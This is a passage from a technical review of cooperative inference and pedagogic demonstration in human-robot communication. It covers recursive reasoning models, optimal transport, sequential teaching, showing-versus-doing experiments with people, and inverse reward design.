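Here $\mathcal{H}(D \mid H)$ is the entropy of the speaker's choices, a measure of how random they are once the meaning is fixed, and $C(d)$ is the cost of an utterance. The speaker thus accepts being understood somewhat less well in return for choosing utterances less selectively. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that the speaker's steps can lower expected utility, which is the average of the bracketed term, contrary to other researchers' conjecture that deeper recursion always improves it.

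They also found that $\alpha = 1$ is a turning point when there are as many utterances as meanings, all meanings are equally likely, utterance costs are zero and the table has no zeros. Speaking at random gives the best value of $G_\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is below 1, and a perfect code does when it is above 1. In their simulations with three meanings, the recursion lost information at $\alpha = 0.9$ and gained it at $\alpha = 1.2$. Most work on cooperative inference sets $\alpha$ to exactly 1.

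Best response can also be much quicker. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a teacher has three data sets for conveying one of three cut-offs, and a literal learner's beliefs are

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A teacher who picks the most convincing data set for each cut-off scores 0.611 with this learner. She uses a different data set for each cut-off, so a learner who knew her method would be right every time, a score of 1. With proportional choice, the score also approaches 1 here because the table is triangular, but reaching 1 would take infinitely many rounds.

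In other tables best response gets stuck. Wang and colleagues warn that if a teacher always picks the most convincing data, she may end up using the same data for several hypotheses. This happens with a table they use for another purpose:

| Data | Left-hand hypothesis | Middle hypothesis | Right-hand hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Middle row | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 1 |

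A literal learner assigns the middle hypothesis a probability of 5/6 after seeing the top row, but only 1/7 after seeing the middle row. The teacher therefore uses the top row for the middle hypothesis, and she has to use it for the left-hand one too. A learner who knows this assigns each of the two hypotheses a probability of 1/2 after seeing the top row. If the learner still interprets the unused middle row literally, the teacher has no reason to switch to it, since 1/7 is worse than 1/2. Each player is now best responding to the other, and the index stays at 2/3. With proportional choice, the index tends to 1 from the same table.

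People do not appear to reason all the way to a fixed point. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the recursion with data from an online game in which listeners guessed which object a speaker meant. The standard model fitted best after one round, at $\alpha = 0.9$, with a correlation of 0.98. More rounds eventually made its predictions worse.

### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. In its original form, from 1781, the problem was to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Wang and colleagues treat teaching as the same kind of problem, with probability in place of earth. The teacher has to assign the probability of each hypothesis to pieces of data, and assigning hypothesis $h$ to data $d$ costs $C_{dh} = -\log P_L(h \mid d)$. The cost is low if the data would convince the learner. A plan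 $P$ gives a probability to every pair of data and hypothesis, and its totals have to match the priors. The best plan minimises

$$\sum_{d,h} C_{dh} P_{dh} - \frac{1}{\lambda} \mathcal{H}(P),$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}(P)$ rewards plans that spread probability widely. Scaling the table with entries $e^{-\lambda C_{dh}}$ produces this plan, and $\lambda = 1$ gives cooperative inference.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) presents the standard result that this problem has only one solution. The two equations of cooperative inference can have several solutions, as the three-ingredient kitchen example shows, but a given starting table and priors lead to a single plan.

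The parameter $\lambda$ resembles $\alpha$, but it raises the entries of the starting table to a power only once, whereas $\alpha$ sharpens the teacher's choice in every round. With three ingredients, the index stays at 3/4 whatever the value of $\lambda$, while $\alpha = 2$ leads to a perfect code. In tables with more varied entries, a large $\lambda$ concentrates the plan on the positive diagonal with the largest product.

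The optimal transport paper *Sharp $O(1/k)$ convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* (2026) proves that, once the entries with nonzero limits are close enough to those limits, the remaining error after $k$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/k$. The table for bread and tomatoes converges at this rate, since its index falls short of 1 by $1/(2k+1)$. It is slow only because one entry is shrinking to zero. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* points out that deleting such entries beforehand leaves the limit unchanged, and doing so here would make the table converge in a single round.

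### One lesson at a time

So far the teacher has chosen data only once. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) let her give several lessons. Before each one, both players rescale the table so that its column totals match the learner's current belief. The teacher then draws a piece of data using the column for the true hypothesis, and the row for that piece of data becomes the learner's new belief. The teacher can work out what the learner believes at each stage because she knows the learner's starting belief and sees every lesson.

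Suppose a sandwich-maker starts with bread 90% of the time and with tomatoes 10% of the time, and a soup-maker starts with each half the time. If the human simply cooks and the robot interprets her accordingly, its average belief in the true dish after one action is 0.595. Cooperative inference raises it to 0.625.

The paper proves that if the table has no zeros and the learner has not ruled out the truth, the learner's belief converges to it. Ordinary Bayesian learning from randomly drawn examples also converges, so the main question is whether cooperation is faster. The paper measures speed by the long-run average rise in the log odds of the truth per lesson. For the sandwich-maker, this is 0.51 with cooperation and 0.37 without. For the soup-maker, it is 0.51 either way. In simulations with random tables, cooperation was faster on average at every size tested. With square tables of more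 than 17 rows, it was faster in all 100 million sampled.

Their navigation example shows that proportional choice can produce only a weak preference for informative moves. A teacher stands at the bottom of a small grid, and the goal is in one of the top corners. If the goal is in the left corner, the teacher can start a shortest path by moving left or up, but only moving left distinguishes this goal from one in the right corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cooperative teacher's first move is left 37% of the time, up 33%, and right, away from the goal, 30%.

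### When the players start from different tables

All these results assume that the teacher and the learner start from the same table, or at least from tables that scale to the same limit. Scaling multiplies whole rows and columns, so it never changes the ratio between the products of two positive diagonals. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* proves that square tables with the same positive diagonals and the same ratios between their products have the same limit. Entries that lie on no positive diagonal can therefore differ by any amount. In the bread and tomatoes example, the players can disagree about how often soup-makers start with bread and still arrive at the same code.

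This also removes the effect of some mistakes about how deeply the other player reasons. Wang and colleagues conclude that a teacher who continues reasoning until it converges reaches the same plan whether she starts with a literal learner or one who already allows for teaching, because both learners' matrices come from scaling the same table.

Disagreement about which data fit which hypotheses is more serious. Wang and colleagues show that the limit depends continuously on the starting table, and they therefore describe cooperative communication as robust. But continuity guarantees only that the harm vanishes as the error approaches zero, and one of their examples shows how slowly that can happen. The teacher uses the three-by-three table above, in which best response got stuck. The learner's table is the same except that the bottom-left entry is 0.1 instead of zero. This creates a second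 positive diagonal, whose product is $5 \times 6 \times 0.1 = 3$, compared with 1 for the original. The index falls from 1 to 0.41. Even an error of 0.001 in that corner would lower it to 0.76.

A larger $\lambda$ makes this worse, although it makes communication more precise when the players agree. At $\lambda = 2$ the paper's formula gives an index of 0.32 (the paper prints 0.25). As $\lambda$ grows, the index falls to zero because the learner settles on a different code from the teacher's.

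Simulations gave more encouraging results for typical tables. Wang and colleagues drew random tables with 100 rows and columns and increased 3% of the entries for one player only. Full mutual reasoning kept more of its effectiveness than the approximation that stops after one step, and its advantage grew with the size of the table.

In the sequential version, further lessons may not repair a mismatch. As the learner approaches certainty, every piece of data leaves its belief in the correct hypothesis close to 1, so a teacher who chooses data in proportion to that belief becomes almost indifferent. If she wrongly thinks the learner has reached this point, she chooses almost at random while the learner still interprets her choices as hints. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* proves that a learner who receives data chosen uniformly at random still becomes certain of one hypothesis.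 The probability that this hypothesis is correct equals the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis when the random data began.

Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023), in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, object to the assumption that teacher and learner share a table. They prove that when both players know the same table and the same priors, the teacher's problem and the learner's problem are a single optimisation problem, so there is "effectively only one agent" and either player could work out the whole code alone. In their view, the real difficulty of communication is that two people never know exactly what the other knows. This criticism comes from within the same line of research, since Shafto also co-wrote the papers on scaling.

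In their alternative, each player has a set of possible plans, and the solution is a pair, one from each set, that minimises a cost. The cost includes a penalty for disagreement and a term that, depending on its weight, either discourages or rewards informative plans. When the players know only each other's priors, the best pair conveys nothing if the cost discourages informative plans, and any shared plan is as good as any other if that term has zero weight. In the zero-weight case, the theory does not determine which plan they should use. Hao and colleagues also found this in simulations, where different starting points led to different plans.

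The recipes in the kitchen example supply the shared table, as long as the robot knows the human's version of them. Suppose she also puts tomatoes in her sandwiches, so both ingredients fit both dishes. She shows each ingredient half the time, regardless of which dish she wants. If the robot's table still has a zero for tomatoes in a sandwich, and the robot has reached the perfect code through recursive reasoning, it will always be certain which dish she wants but will be right only half the time.

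## Showing a task and doing it: what makes an action pedagogic

Unlike a teacher in cooperative inference, the human in an assistance game also has a task to do. Her action is *pedagogic* if she chooses it partly for its effect on the robot's belief. An onlooker cannot always tell whether an action is pedagogic, because a cook may start her soup with tomatoes to inform the robot or because they were nearest. A pedagogic human may act differently in the same kitchen once the robot knows what she wants, whereas a literal human's policy does not depend on what the robot believes.

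### A slight preference for staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game about office supplies to prove that acting as a lone expert can be the wrong move, even when the robot expects exactly that. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earn

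$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta) q.$$

Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts out considering every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

A lone expert makes whatever earns most on her own turn. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A literal robot that sees two staples therefore concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. It does best by acting on the average of its belief, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

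Suppose that the human slightly prefers staples, with $\theta = 0.49$. Her options are:

| Human makes | Reward from her turn | Robot then makes | Reward from its turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert's choice is two staples, but one of each is better. Choosing one of each gives her 0.02 less on her own turn but 4.10 more on the robot's.

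When $\theta$ is below 0.5, making one of each lowers the value of what she makes herself by $1-2\theta$ and raises the robot's contribution by $90\theta - 40$. The gain exceeds the loss when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a human who prefers paperclips should make one of each when $\theta$ is below $51/92$, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same thresholds. The robot's best responses to this new policy are the same as before, so neither player would gain by changing policy, and the pair is an equilibrium.

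She does not always teach. A robot that knew $\theta$ would switch from 90 staples to 50 of each at $\theta = 4/9$, or about 0.444. When $\theta$ is just above this value, she still lets the robot make 90 staples, because she would lose more by correcting it than she would gain.

Over all values of $\theta$, the expected total in this game rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because the human departs from the expert's choice in just 11% of cases. But one game in which the expert's policy is not a best response is enough to prove the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn instead of ones that maximise reward.

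### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

To see how much this matters in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts again from a random square and steers itself. The reward depends on how close the robot is to certain points. The robot knows where these points are, but not how good or bad each one is.

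The expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, which teaches the robot where the maximum is and little else. The instructive human instead chooses the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

$\phi(\tau)$ measures how much time the path spends near each point, so the first term is the reward she collects. The vector $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with her preferences. The second term therefore penalises a path that would mislead the robot about her preferences, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The paper's illustration has two areas of high reward, and she visits both.

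The simulations used 500 random sets of preferences and grids with three or ten such features. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward through wrong inferences and estimated the reward function more accurately ($p < 0.0001$ on every measure). The measures do not include what the human gave up while demonstrating, so the results show that the robot learned more, but not how much the pair gained overall.

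The result also depended on how the robot predicted people would act. The IRL method in this experiment controls this with a parameter, $\lambda$, which works like $\beta$. The instructive human did best when $\lambda$ had an intermediate value. At $\lambda = 0$, the robot learns nothing from her. At very high values, it predicts that people with many different preferences will take the same path, so she has no way to show which of those preferences is hers.

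### Paths chosen for what they reveal

Real people also act differently when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives the example of someone cooking a chicken. When she shows a novice how to do it, she may wash her hands where the novice can see, to signal that raw meat must not touch the other food.

Their model, *pedagogical IRL*, applies the Bayesian rule for choosing examples to whole paths. The demonstrator has in mind an observer who uses ordinary IRL. If $P_{\text{observe}}(\theta \mid j)$ is that observer's belief in the true reward function after seeing a path $j$, she chooses the path with probability

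$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid \theta) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(\theta \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

Reward affects her choice only through the observer's interpretation. In this model, she has no reason to avoid a path with very low reward if it convinces the observer.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group only had to reach the goal. The other had to show a partner where it was, and the experimenters promised them a bonus based on the partner's success. If the goal is up and to the right, and another possible goal is in the lower right corner, going right first fits both, while going up first rules out the corner. Either route identifies the goal by the end, but the group showing it took the more revealing one more often, an average of 1.82 times per goal compared with 1.05 for the other group. They also swerved more on the way to the goal in the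 corner, which the model does not predict.

### The coloured tiles

The second experiment used a harder lesson. People steered a circle across a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles were safe, meaning they did not affect the score. Each step on a dangerous tile lost 2 points. Orange, purple and blue could each be safe or dangerous, so there were $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions.

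Everyone first practised finding out which colours were safe and using that knowledge on a new grid. The experimenters then told them which colours were safe in each round and paid them two cents a point. The analysis included 58 people, 29 in each condition. Those in the "do" condition played only for these points. The experimenters told those in the "show" condition that another person would also watch their moves, without seeing the points, and then play on a different grid. The points this partner earned would count towards the bonus of the person being watched.

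The design depends on the partner playing on a different grid. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that if the partner had to play on the same grid, the best way to teach would be to do the task efficiently and let the partner copy it. Showing differs from doing only when the partner has to apply the lesson to something else.

People in the "do" condition mostly took efficient routes. Those in the "show" condition wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe tiles of different colours.

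| Measure | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Average number of returns to a tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the two groups earned about the same number of points. Stepping on a safe tile did not reduce the score, so people could give these lessons without losing points, though the lessons took time.

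### Planning over the observer's belief

Pedagogical IRL has trouble with loops, because it compares complete paths from a list and the list has to stop at some length. It also has no direct way to weigh a lesson against its cost. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model in which the demonstrator plans one step at a time and keeps track of what the observer believes. Her reward for a step is

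$$R_{\text{show}} = R(s, a, s') + \kappa \big(b'(\theta) - b(\theta)\big),$$

where $R(s, a, s')$ is the ordinary task reward, and $b(\theta)$ and $b'(\theta)$ are the observer's belief in the true reward function before and after the step. The weight $\kappa$ sets how many points she would give up to move the observer from certain disbelief to certainty. At $\kappa = 0$ she just does the task. The 2020 paper uses the same model but writes the weight as $\beta$.

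If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the belief terms along a path add up to $\kappa$ times the difference between the observer's final and initial beliefs. A loop in the path therefore adds nothing to this sum unless it convinces the observer further.

A small example shows why it sometimes does. Suppose orange is safe, the observer thinks this has a probability of 0.5, and the demonstrator can sidestep onto an orange tile at a cost of half a point. If orange were dangerous, the sidestep would cost 2.5 points. With a Boltzmann parameter of 1, an observer who assumes she is only doing the task expects her to sidestep with probability 0.38 if orange is safe and 0.08 if it is dangerous. Leave out what the observer would conclude if she declined. At $\kappa = 5$, successive sidesteps have these effects:

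| Sidestep | Observer's belief that orange is safe | Gain from the belief term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | 1.66 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

She steps onto orange twice and then stops. In the model, the second sidestep is a different move from the first, because the observer's belief has changed in between. To someone who ignores the observer, it looks like the same mistake repeated.

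When Ho and colleagues refitted the tile data in 2018, the belief term significantly improved the model's fit for seven of the eight reward functions when people were showing, but for only one when they were doing. In 2020, Ho and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately and found that the belief term had an average weight of 5.31 for showing and 2.55 for doing. The second figure is weak evidence that people teach a little even when unasked, since a model without the belief term fitted the "do" group about as well ($p = 0.15$). That simpler model fitted the "show" group far worse ($p < 10^{-39}$), even though its level of randomness could be adjusted to fit the data, so the group's extra moves were purposeful.

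People will also take risks to inform someone. In another experiment in the 2020 paper, 80 people crossed a grid on which red tiles deducted 10 points and green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four and weak ones once in four. People who were showing the task gained 50 points if a partner correctly identified the jumpers as strong or weak, and lost 50 if the partner was wrong. They made more jumps than people who were doing the task, and the odds that a given jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high.

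With strong jumpers, trying to leap over a red tile loses 2.5 points on average. A correct answer from the partner is worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so the attempt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. But a demonstrator who thinks the partner counts only successful jumps could supply the same data by jumping over harmless tiles. The red tile adds information only for a partner who reasons that nobody would try this with a weak jumper. Ho and colleagues found that only a model with an observer who reasons this way predicted the extra risky jumps.

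### Teaching as an end and teaching as a means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with research on optimal teaching, in which the teacher's objective is efficient learning. The models of Ho and colleagues are closer to optimal teaching. When $\kappa$ is above zero, the demonstrator values the observer having a true belief, whether or not anyone will ever use it. The human who makes one staple and one paperclip has no such term in her reward. She teaches only because an informed robot helps her more.

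Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write this second kind of human into a formula. Their pedagogic human gives an action the value

$$Q^{H}(s, b, a^H; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a^R}\big[Q(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big],$$

averaged over the ways a literal robot might respond after seeing $a^H$. The value $Q$ inside the brackets is what the two would earn if the robot knew the goal from the next step on. The robot's belief $b$ matters to her only because it affects what the robot does. Milli and Dragan describe the same choice as two ways of scoring one game, by the reward the robot later earns or by the accuracy of its inference.

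In the tile experiment, teaching was a means, because demonstrators were promised a share in their partner's points, but the model that Ho and colleagues fitted to the data rewards the partner's belief itself. Their $\kappa$ therefore stands in for what the partner's knowledge was worth to the demonstrator. The two would match exactly if the partner acted on each possible reward function with a probability equal to the belief in it, and if being right always earned $\kappa$ more than being wrong.

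Neither condition holds in general. A robot that best-responds changes its action only when its belief crosses some threshold, so a lesson that moves the belief without crossing a threshold is wasted. The $\kappa$ term also penalises all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. A partner who wrongly trusts a dangerous colour loses 2 points at every step, while one who wrongly fears a safe colour may lose nothing by avoiding it.

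In the staples game, the two kinds of teacher can even choose different actions. When the human with $\theta = 0.49$ makes one of each, the literal robot wrongly becomes certain that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, because an expert working alone would make one of each only at that value. Two staples would have kept 0.49 among the possibilities, so a human who wanted the robot to have a true belief would make two staples. A human who wants office supplies makes one of each, because the false belief leads the robot to the right action.

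The orange tile separates the two kinds more gradually. Suppose the partner will later have one chance to save 0.6 points by crossing an orange tile. A partner who maximises expected points will cross if they think the probability that orange is safe is above 0.7.

When a signal carries no penalty, both kinds of teacher give it, so observers cannot tell from it which kind a demonstrator is. One sidestep without a penalty brings the partner's belief to 0.81, which is enough for the partner to take the shortcut. After that, a demonstrator who teaches as a means has no reason to continue or to stop. A soup-maker who starts with tomatoes could likewise be either kind of teacher. Most of the looping in the tile experiment also carried no penalty, so it does not distinguish the two kinds.

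The two demonstrators act differently when a detour loses points. If each sidestep loses half a point, the demonstrator with $\kappa = 5$ still makes two. The one who teaches as a means makes only one, because the partner will then take the shortcut and a second sidestep would change nothing. If the shortcut saved only 0.4 points, she would make none. How many points she will give up to teach depends on how much the partner can still help. In the staples game, if the robot could make only 9 of one item or 5 of each, making one of each would be worthwhile for her only if $\theta$ were at least 0.455, instead of 0.446. A fixed $\kappa$ does not adjust for how much the robot has left to do.

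A demonstrator and a human who teaches as a means to an end are easiest to tell apart on a last turn, after which the robot never acts. A demonstrator with $\kappa = 5$ still makes her two sidesteps, even though the observer will not use what it learns. The human who teaches as a means goes straight to the goal, just as a literal human would.

In Ho and colleagues' work, people doing the task had no observer, and those showing it expected the observer either to play afterwards or to answer a question for money. They did not test a group with an observer who would watch but never act. Such a group could reveal whether people go on teaching when the lesson has no further use.

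## How the inferred reward changes when the human is read as a teacher

A pragmatic robot and a literal robot can form different beliefs after observing the same action. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a human who walks to her goal while a robot, which already knows that pavement is fine to cross, tries to learn whether grass is too. One route crosses the grass, the other stays on the pavement, and both are equally good for reaching the goal.

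If grass is off limits, the human takes the pavement. If grass is fine, a literal human has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time. A pedagogic human always takes the grass, because that shows the robot that grass is fine.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. The literal robot's belief that grass is fine falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

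The pragmatic robot assumes that the human would have crossed the grass if grass were fine, so it gives the pavement route a probability of 0 in that case. When she takes the pavement, its belief that grass is fine falls to 0. If she crosses the grass instead, both robots become certain that grass is fine.

The robot's belief that the grass is fine drops to 0 only if she always takes the grass when it is fine. Suppose she instead chooses each path in proportion to the belief it would produce in a literal robot, as in cooperative inference with $\alpha = 1$. When the grass is fine, that belief is 1 after grass and 1/3 after pavement, so she takes the grass three times in four. A pragmatic robot that knows this and sees her take the pavement believes with probability 1/5 that the grass is fine. A literal robot would need to see her take the pavement on two walks to reach 1/5, and on seven to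 fall below 1%.

### Stronger conclusions from the same action

In the tile example, the demonstrator can give up half a point to sidestep onto a safe orange tile. When a literal observer saw her do this, its belief that orange is safe rose from 0.5 to 0.83.

A pragmatic observer knows that she also values informing, with $\kappa = 5$. Suppose she looks only one step ahead, and again leave out what the observer would conclude if she declined. If orange is safe, the sidestep is worth $1.66 - 0.50 = 1.16$ to her, so she takes it with probability 0.76. If orange is dangerous, it would cost her 2.5 points and also mislead the observer, for a total of $-4.16$, and she takes it with probability 0.015. The pragmatic observer's belief that orange is safe is therefore

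$$\frac{0.76}{0.76 + 0.015} \approx 0.98.$$

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues call this *inferential amplification*. They use infant experiments by Hernik and Csibra to show that addressing the learner adds little if the demonstration has no content. In the experiments, a woman placed an upturned flower pot over a banana. When she addressed the infants and the banana came out peeled, they looked longer at later scenes in which the pot seemed to have the opposite effect, and they kept doing so. When she didn't address them, the difference disappeared after the first test scenes. When she addressed them but the banana came out unchanged, the experimenters detected no difference.

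### Conclusions from what she did not do

Her walk on the pavement is informative because she could have crossed the grass. A literal robot can learn from this too, but it learns less when she has more routes to choose from. Suppose there are ten equally good routes and only one crosses the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human still stays on the pavement nine times in ten, so seeing her there lowers the literal robot's belief that it is allowed only from 0.5 to $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.47$. The pragmatic robot assumes that she would always cross the grass if it were allowed. If that is right, its belief should still fall to 0.

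With a less determined teacher, most of this advantage disappears, because staying on the pavement is strong evidence against the grass only if she would probably have crossed it had it been fine. If she again chooses in proportion to the literal robot's belief, she takes one of the nine pavement routes 81% of the time even when grass is fine, and the pragmatic robot's belief settles at 0.45.

Infants seem to take the available alternatives into account. In an experiment by Király and colleagues that Ho and colleagues reanalyse, an adult bent down and turned on a light with her head while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. Infants she had addressed first were more likely to copy the head movement if her hands had been free. The experimenters detected no such difference among infants she had not addressed. Ho and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern because an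 adult who is teaching and has free hands would use her head only if using it mattered. They built the model after the results were known, so the match shows that their account can explain the behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

### Detours and loops

A literal robot has two ways to explain a detour. It can put it down to error, or it can conclude that the human enjoys something along the way. Suppose she steps from an orange tile to a purple one, back to orange, and on to purple again before going to the goal. The robot thinks that the colours are probably just harmless, but gives a probability of 0.05 to the idea that she likes standing on them. Say a literal human would make this loop 1% of the time if the colours were harmless and 50% of the time if she liked them. The literal robot's belief that she likes them jumps to

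$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.72.$$

If a pedagogic human would make the loop half the time in either case, because it shows that both colours are safe, the pragmatic robot's belief stays at 0.05. In the tile experiment, none of the eight possible reward functions gave points for standing on a colour, so a literal observer could only interpret the loops as mistakes. Even read as mistakes, the loops were informative, because the same steps would have lost points on dangerous tiles.

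Ho and colleagues call the pragmatic explanation *deviation attribution*, and find it in an experiment by Butler and Markman. While tidying a table, an adult put a wooden block down on some paper clips, which stuck to it. This didn't help with the tidying, so a literal observer has to treat it as noise. The adult either said "Look, watch this" first, placed the block deliberately without speaking, or seemed to drop it by accident. The experimenters then gave the children blocks that were not magnetic, and used how long they kept trying them to measure how strongly they expected magnetism. Four-year-olds tried longest after "Look, watch this", with no detectable difference between the other two groups. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

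### What adult observers infer

The studies with children varied how the adult introduced the action. In 2018, Ho and colleagues separately varied whether the demonstrator was teaching and whether the observer thought so. They used all 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment, half from people doing the task and half from people showing it, and assigned each one to four new observers. They told only two of the four that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Each observer watched one demonstration, judged all three colours, and won or lost five cents per answer.

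| Change | Odds of a correct answer | Confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator was showing, not doing | 1.5 times as high | +3.3 |
| Observer expected to be shown | 1.14 times as high | +3.6 |

At these odds, an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 86% of the time with a teaching demonstrator and 82% with the hint. The hint raised confidence as much as real teaching did but improved accuracy much less. The later analysis in *Communication in Action* found no sign that the hint improved accuracy more when the demonstrator was actually showing ($p = 0.52$), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

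A second experiment, with 320 observers, used the jumper tiles. Each observer watched one person play 16 rounds and judged in each whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high when the player was showing, based on the reported coefficient (the paper prints 2.31). The hint made no significant difference ($p = 0.90$). Ho and colleagues suggest that it had little to add because observers had to distinguish only two possibilities instead of eight. There is strong evidence that adults learn more from teachers, but the only evidence that they gain from reading them as teachers is one small effect that barely reached significance.

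A robot can learn more from a pedagogic human even if it doesn't model her as a teacher. Ho and colleagues gave the tile demonstrations to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that searches for the reward weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable. The algorithm doesn't account for teaching, but it still recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. Pragmatic reading is therefore worth adding only if it improves on what a literal robot already gains from showing.

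### Artificial teachers and learners

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, measured both contributions with two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. The 35 goals included putting two particular blocks close together and building a pyramid. Suppose the green and red blocks are side by side, and the teacher wants to show "blue close to green". If it moves the blue block to the green one, blue also ends up close to red. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids the ambiguity.

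The naive teacher learned only to reach every goal. During training, whenever the pedagogical teacher reached a goal, it also used Bayes' rule to infer the most probable goal from its own movements and policy. It received an extra reward if that matched the goal it had pursued. In 500 situations chosen to be ambiguous, the naive teacher gave an ambiguous demonstration 64% of the time and the pedagogical teacher 9%.

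The learner inferred the teacher's goal by the same calculation, using its own policy to judge how probable the movements were under each goal. The teacher said whether the guess was right, and the learner kept the demonstration for training only if it was. Unlike the literal learner, the pragmatic learner also earned the extra reward for recognising its own goals.

The scores below multiply the share of goals the learner inferred correctly by the share it could reach.

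| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, the reverse of what Ho and colleagues found in people. "Pragmatic" means something different here, though. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that their learner has no model of the teacher's policy. It trains itself to act unambiguously, then interprets the teacher as it would interpret itself. This imitates a pragmatic reading, because a learner that avoids ambiguous movements will treat them as improbable in others. But it also improves the learner's inferences when the teacher is naive, so the gain in the second row does not come from correctly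 expecting the teacher to teach.

The paper also reports that learners with pedagogical demonstrations reached 90% of the goals about twice as fast as a learner with none. The comparison therefore measures the value of having a teacher at all.

A smaller game tests whether a learner can learn from what a tutor avoids. In Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, a tutor draws two balls from a bucket in which purple is the most common colour. Certain pairs of orange and pink balls achieve a goal, and purple balls never do. If the tutor draws purple less often than expected five times in a row, the pragmatic learner concludes that purple is useless. Pairing this learner with a pedagogical tutor gave the best results. However, any tutor that was only pursuing a goal would also avoid purple, so the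 learner could reach this conclusion without assuming that the tutor is teaching.

### Reading a written reward function

People also convey what they want by writing a reward function, and a robot can take that function literally or consider why they wrote it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which her reward function does not penalise, and if it takes the function literally, it drives into the lava.

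Their alternative treats the written function as evidence about the one she has in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intends, and $\tilde M$ the environment she was designing for. The model assumes that she chooses $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

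Here $\xi$ is the path the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed the written weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ records the path's features, such as its length and the time spent on grass. Alice is therefore likely to write a function if it would lead to behaviour she truly values in the environment she had in mind. Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule to get a belief about $w^*$ from the function she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Alice to the speaker in models of pragmatic language.

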